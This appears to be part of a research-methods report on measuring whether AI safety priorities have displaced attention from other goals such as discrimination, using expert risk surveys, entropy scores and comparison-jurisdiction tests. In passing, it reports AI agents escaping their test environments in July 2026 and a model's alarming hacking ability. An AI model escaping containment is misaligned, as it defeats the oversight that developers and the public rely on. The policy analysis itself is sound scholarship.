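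The study has too little evidence about regulation to support its argument. Silva and Oduro write that AI safety has shifted politicians' attention away from present harms, but they support this with other people's work, and their own data don't cover laws, budgets or officials. They suggest that AI safety has this effect through the safety frameworks that companies publish, which determine which tests developers build and so affect what researchers can fund and publish. Most of the frameworks set no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception because it requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes.

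The EU code's drafters relied on such frameworks when they chose which risks companies must assess, so the link is plausible in at least one case. But regulators who want to test for bias have research to draw on. The ethics papers include 178 on auditing, compared with 13 among the safety papers. If American agencies neglect biased hiring software, a shortage of published methods is unlikely to be the reason.

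## How an imbalance could be detected

A government's AI policy can be out of balance even if no priority has displaced anything. For example, the government might have had fifty officials promoting AI exports and none checking hiring software since long before legislators began discussing extinction risk from AI. A priority can also improve the balance by taking staff from a goal that had more than it needed. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether the portfolio (all the goals a government pursues on AI, with the effort given to each) is out of balance, and whether an agreed priority caused the imbalance.

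Judging balance requires a reference point, a standard for how much effort each goal ought to get. Finding out whether the priority caused an imbalance requires an estimate of *A*₀, the effort a goal would have received without the priority. A gap between what experts fear and what laws cover may be older than the priority, so it does not prove displacement, though critics often treat it as proof.

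### Expert ratings as a reference point

The most detailed expert ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 people in 37 countries who work on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered the same 24 risks as the counts of federal documents. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected from it over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to democracy.

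The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and companies add no new safeguards for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
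| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Pollution and jobs, which critics often say safety has pushed aside, therefore rank beside weapons in a survey of AI risk specialists, but federal documents mention both far less often than weapons. The gap is widest for concentration of power, which only 21 of the 684 documents mention and one covers in detail, although competition law deals with part of the problem.

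The trade publication TechTarget reads the survey as a sign that policymakers are responding to security threats while putting off fairness, labour and concentrated power. The survey didn't ask about policy, so it can't show this by itself. It also supports some of the attention to security, since weapons and dangerous capabilities top its list.

The experts probably overstate some of these dangers. Many volunteered for the survey, and those who did may be more worried about AI than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also point to research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Each expert rated only risks in fields they claimed to know, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Almost four in five participants came from Europe or North America.

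The scale may also favour sudden harms over gradual ones, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. It is easy to picture an engineered pathogen killing a million people, but harder to decide when thousands of unfair rejections a week add up to a catastrophe. The ranking changes with the question too. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the researchers asked everyone to name their three biggest concerns. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists.

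### Public opinion, incidents and the value of extra effort

Public priorities have more democratic authority than expert ratings, but people worry most about harms they can see, so a poll will tend to understate discrimination by hidden software. Public attention also concentrates on a few issues at a time. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (2018) measured it with Google searches and found it less evenly spread than media attention, with a single issue crowding out nearly everything else on some days.

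A priority can also change the opinions against which policy is judged. If leaders talk about rogue AI for a year and voters come to share their concern, a policy dominated by rogue AI will look balanced against the latest poll. Expert opinion has the same problem, since the Delphi survey took place more than two years after the statement on extinction. Ratings from before a priority took hold are less likely to have been influenced by it, but they will miss dangers that have since become real.

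Counting recorded incidents avoids relying on anyone's predictions, but the count depends heavily on who keeps the records. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a strange chatbot than a slightly biased credit score. Laws also affect the count. After California required large developers to report critical safety incidents, more records of such incidents could be expected even if the danger had not changed. Past incidents are also a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. Before July 2026, anyone who allocated effort by past incidents would have given almost none to AI agents escaping their test environments.

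Economists would judge balance by how much good the next unit of effort would do. Suppose one risk causes 100 units of expected harm a year and an extra inspector would prevent one unit, while another risk causes 20 units and an extra inspector would prevent three. ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, so the larger risk would get five times as much. But an extra inspector would prevent three times as much harm on the smaller one. Effort is balanced in this sense when moving an inspector from one goal to another would not prevent more harm.

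This is the best standard in principle, but nobody has the figures to apply it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is. Their two scenarios offer a hint, since mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half and the chance from weapons by about 40 per cent. But they warn that risks with higher starting values had more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different policies. The value of extra effort also depends on the kind of rule. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* argues that another voluntary framework would add little for any risk, so a government could appear to fill a gap while benefiting almost no one.

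Each reference point has a different bias, so a researcher should use several. If comparisons with expert ratings, earlier polls and incident records all suggest that a goal is neglected, that is much better evidence of imbalance than a large gap in one comparison.

### The attention divergence score

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* turns a comparison with expert ratings into a number. The Delphi experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The researchers converted each rating *r* to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

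attention divergence = (*r* − 1)/4 − *s*

Here *s* is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. Experts gave finance and insurance a 5 for fraud, which converts to 1, and 20 per cent of the documents mentioning fraud also mention finance. The score is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A positive score means the rating exceeds the coverage, and a negative score means the reverse.

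Finance had the largest overall gap. Its median rating was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad group of risks mention it. Finance and health care had the largest gaps when the researchers also considered how detailed the coverage was. General law, which the documents leave out, heavily regulates both sectors, so the gaps may be much smaller in practice. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design but had no influence on the data collection or analysis.

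Most scores are positive because of how the formula works. A middling rating of 3 converts to 0.5, so half of the documents on a risk would have to mention the sector for the score to reach zero. If all 14 sectors had a rating of 3, the average document on that risk would have to mention seven of them for every score to reach zero, but the federal documents mention about four each. Most laws deal with one or two subjects, as they should, and this counts as neglect under the formula. The researchers say the scores rank sectors and do not measure the size of any gap.

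The researchers calculate each sector's combined score by squaring its 24 separate scores, averaging them and taking the square root. Squaring removes the minus signs, so too much coverage raises the combined score just as too little does. The welfare of AI systems, the one risk that no document mentions, also adds to every sector's combined score, although finance still had the largest attention gap when the researchers left that risk out.

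The same formula could compare goals by using experts' severity ratings in place of vulnerability, though only the order of the scores would mean much. Weapons would score 0.46 and concentration of power 0.59. Competitive dynamics would score 0.26, which counts as neglect even though more than a third of the documents mention it. The experts rated all three between 3.47 and 3.49 out of 5, so nearly all the difference comes from the document counts.

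Yearly scores wouldn't reveal much more. If the expert ratings stay the same, the score changes only when the document share changes, by the same amount in the opposite direction. A rising or falling share is not evidence of displacement on its own.

### Entropy, and why a falling score can be harmless

Entropy has the same weakness, although it needs no opinion about what each goal deserves. The study of leaders' speeches used Shannon entropy, whose maximum depends on the number of topics. Normalized entropy divides by that maximum, so the score always runs from 0, when one goal gets everything, to 1, when all goals get equal attention:

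*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ) / ln *n*

Each *p* is one goal's share of the documents and *n* is the number of goals. In *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014) compared this entropy formula with an index that economists use to detect monopolies. They preferred entropy because it responds better to small changes when attention is very concentrated or very even. They advise normalizing entropy unless the number of categories is itself of interest.

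Suppose that five regulatory goals have 20 documents each, so every share is 0.2 and the score is 1. A year later, catastrophic risk has 120 documents and the other four goals still have 20 each, so the shares are 0.6 for catastrophic risk and 0.1 for each of the others. The large share contributes 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.306 and each small one contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total of 1.228. Dividing by ln 5 (1.609) gives a score of 0.76. The score has dropped by almost a quarter, although no goal has fewer documents than before.

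Other changes from the same starting point show how little the score reveals about losses:

| Documents a year later, with the priority first | Score | Change for the other four goals |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.76 | None |
| 70, 70, 50, 10, 0 | 0.77 | Two gain, one loses half, one loses everything |
| 36, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 0.96 | Each loses four |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 | Each loses half |

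If the other goals would have kept their 20 documents without the priority, there is displacement in the third row and none in the top row, even though the third row's score looks much better.

Lewallen (2026) points out in *Big & rich* that many different distributions produce almost the same entropy, as the top two rows illustrate. Lewallen proposes measuring richness (how broad the attention is) and evenness (how equally it is spread) separately. The richness measure would immediately show that a goal had dropped to zero. The entropy score also doesn't show which goal leads. It would still be 0.76 if discrimination had 120 documents and catastrophic risk had 20.

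*Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* (2018) addresses that limitation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each goal's share with its share in the previous period. The divergence is zero if no share has changed. If discrimination and catastrophic risk swapped shares from one year to the next, entropy would stay the same but the divergence would be 1.29 bits. This shows how much attention shifted, but still not why.

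### A test for displacement

To test whether a priority displaced other regulatory goals, a researcher needs an event with a known date. The 2023 statement on extinction has a known date, but it came six months after ChatGPT, when growing interest in every AI issue could have hidden any displacement. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better choice because no legislator planned it. However, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had already caused alarm that April, and according to TechTarget, that alarm prompted an executive order on early government access to new models. The safest comparison would therefore be between the period before April and the period after July.

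The researcher would then count hearings, bills, staff and enforcement actions for each goal, going back several years. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) shows how to do this for hearings in Congress. Its researchers searched transcripts for a few keywords, used the results to build a longer list, and kept hearings in which terms from that list appeared more than ten times. They then asked a language model whether each hearing was mainly about the issue, which left 26 hearings on abortion and 14 on genetically modified organisms. An AI hearing may cover several goals, so counting the questions on each goal would be better than counting whole hearings.

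Next comes a comparison jurisdiction, where the priority did not take hold or took hold later. If *A* is the number of hearings in the legislature under study and *B* the number in the comparison, then

*A*₀ ≈ *A*(before) + [*B*(after) − *B*(before)]

In the example at the start of this subject, hearings on discriminatory AI rose from eight to ten. If they rose from eight to 14 in a similar legislature without the priority, the estimate of *A*₀ is 8 + 6 = 14, and the priority displaced an estimated four hearings. The estimate is credible only if the number of these hearings followed similar trends in the two legislatures for some years beforehand.

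A clean comparison will be hard to find because news of the attack reached every capital. Researchers could check whether other goals lost the most time in the places that spent the most time on rogue AI. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) offers speeches from 28 European parliaments, sorted into 21 policy topics. These topics are broad, such as health and government operations, so researchers would still have to find the speeches on AI and sort them by goal. For laws and strategies, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses the official documents of seven countries and the EU, and records a cut-off date for each set. Its scores cover risk, protections for affected people and public benefit, so researchers could score earlier versions of the same documents to see which of these changed. But the framework covers only what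 the documents provide on paper.

Losses take time to appear, since agencies wait for budgets and bills pass slowly. The size of a loss can also build up, because what an institution did last year affects what it does this year, which is why Jennings and colleagues controlled for the previous year's agenda. A simple version of their approach is

*E*ₜ = *a* + *r*·*E*ₜ₋₁ + *b*·*S*ₜ₋ₖ

*E* is the effort on a goal in year *t*, *S* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, *k* is the delay, and *b* is the immediate effect. If *b* is −3 hearings and a third of any change carries over to the next year (*r* = 1/3), the goal loses three hearings in the first year and four in the second. The change levels off at *b*/(1 − *r*), a loss of 4.5 hearings a year. A researcher who stopped measuring after one year would miss a third of that loss.

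The last step is to check whether the government openly reversed its policy. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, so a fall in federal work on bias after that date can't count as displacement without further evidence. The researcher can compare work on discriminatory AI with work on discrimination that involves no software. If both fall equally, the government has turned against the goal. If only the AI work falls while attention to rogue AI rises, displacement is more likely. The researcher should also check whether control of the legislature changed, as it will in Congress in January 2027 because Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms.

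### Results that would count against displacement

Several results would count against the claim that safety priorities displaced another goal:

- Work on the goal began to fall before the event.
- It fell just as much where rogue AI got little attention.
- It fell equally in areas that have nothing to do with AI.
- It held steady or grew relative to the comparison, for long enough that a delayed loss would have appeared.

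The last result needs a large sample. If a legislature holds about eight hearings a year on a goal, the number will often vary by three either way by chance, so a researcher could easily miss a real loss of four. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of a quarter would require roughly 220 hearings in each period, and more once the study includes a comparison. No single legislature holds that many on one AI goal. Parliamentary speeches are numerous enough, but they are weaker evidence of effort.

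Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, such as a quarter of the hearings. If the likely range of estimates excludes a loss that large, they have evidence against displacement. If the range runs from a loss of half to a gain of half, they have learned almost nothing, and neither side should cite the study as evidence.

| Record | What is public | What is missing |
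|---|---|---|
| Hearings in Congress | Most transcripts, dates and witness lists | Hearings that chairs considered and dropped |
| Bills | Texts, sponsors, dates and recorded votes | Clauses that sponsors traded away before introducing a bill |
| Staff | Agency budgets and headcounts | Hours spent on each AI goal |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits and settlements | Complaints that officials set aside, and whether software was involved |
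| Expert ratings | Data from the 2025 survey | Comparable ratings from before 2023 |

Staff hours are the most serious omission, because an agency can keep a goal on its website for years after reassigning everyone who worked on it. Legislatures could require agencies to report how staff divide their time among AI goals. Auditors could also investigate, as the GAO did when it examined how emergency grants favoured terrorism preparedness.

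### Gaming the numbers

Once officials know that someone is measuring balance, they can improve the score without changing the policy. If the government with 120 documents on catastrophic risk and 20 on each of four other goals adds a sentence on each of those four goals to all 120 documents, the counts of mentions become almost equal. The score rises from 0.76 to more than 0.99, but nobody gains any protection. Counting only enforceable rules makes this harder, since a legislature can't easily add a penalty to 120 documents. But even the top score in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, which requires enforceable provisions, reflects what the drafters intended and not whether the rule works.

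Critics of a policy can also manipulate the score by adding categories. If the five goals have equal shares and someone adds a sixth category that no document covers, normalized entropy drops from 1 to 0.90 even though no law has changed. Splitting one neglected harm into three has a similar effect. To prevent both, researchers can publish their categories before they collect the documents and then keep them fixed.

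### Misclassified documents

Classification errors can create or hide a trend even when nobody is trying to manipulate the results. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), avoiding this requires that a model's errors average zero for every combination of the factors under study. If the model makes more mistakes in one year or country than in another, the comparison will be biased, and the result can depend on which model the researchers chose.

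Suppose a model finds every document on discrimination but also wrongly includes one in ten of the rest, much as the model behind the federal count tended to give too much credit. In the first year, 20 of 100 documents are about discrimination. The model adds eight of the other 80 and reports 28. In the second year, 12 of 200 documents are about discrimination. The model adds about 19 of the other 188 and reports about 31. The reported count has risen even though the actual number of documents about discrimination has fallen by 40 per cent.

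People can check a sample to estimate the error rate, then use it to correct the reported share. With a reported share of 15.4 per cent and an error rate of 10 per cent, the true share is (0.154 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.06, or 12 documents. If the checkers instead estimated the error rate at 8 per cent, they would get 16 documents. They also need a new sample for each period because officials change their vocabulary, as American agencies did when they replaced "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

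*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares three ways of using human labels. Using only the texts that people have labelled avoids the model's bias but gives imprecise estimates, because the sample is small. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where they exist is more precise, but leaves the model's errors in the other texts. Design-based supervised learning combines both kinds of label and corrects for the model's errors. It works however biased the model is, provided that researchers chose the human-labelled texts at random with known probabilities. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections, including an R package.

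Some classifiers score each text and count it as positive above a threshold, so the choice of threshold also matters. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) says one way to choose it is to reproduce the share of positives in a hand-labelled set. Resetting the threshold every year to match the original share would erase the change the study was meant to find. The paper also notes that annotation teams have different habits, so two people should label the same documents independently before anyone treats their labels as correct.

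Such elaborate methods may be unnecessary for the 684 federal documents. A small team could read all those that mention discrimination, weapons or loss of control, as Schiff did alone with the earlier strategy papers, and sort them by year.
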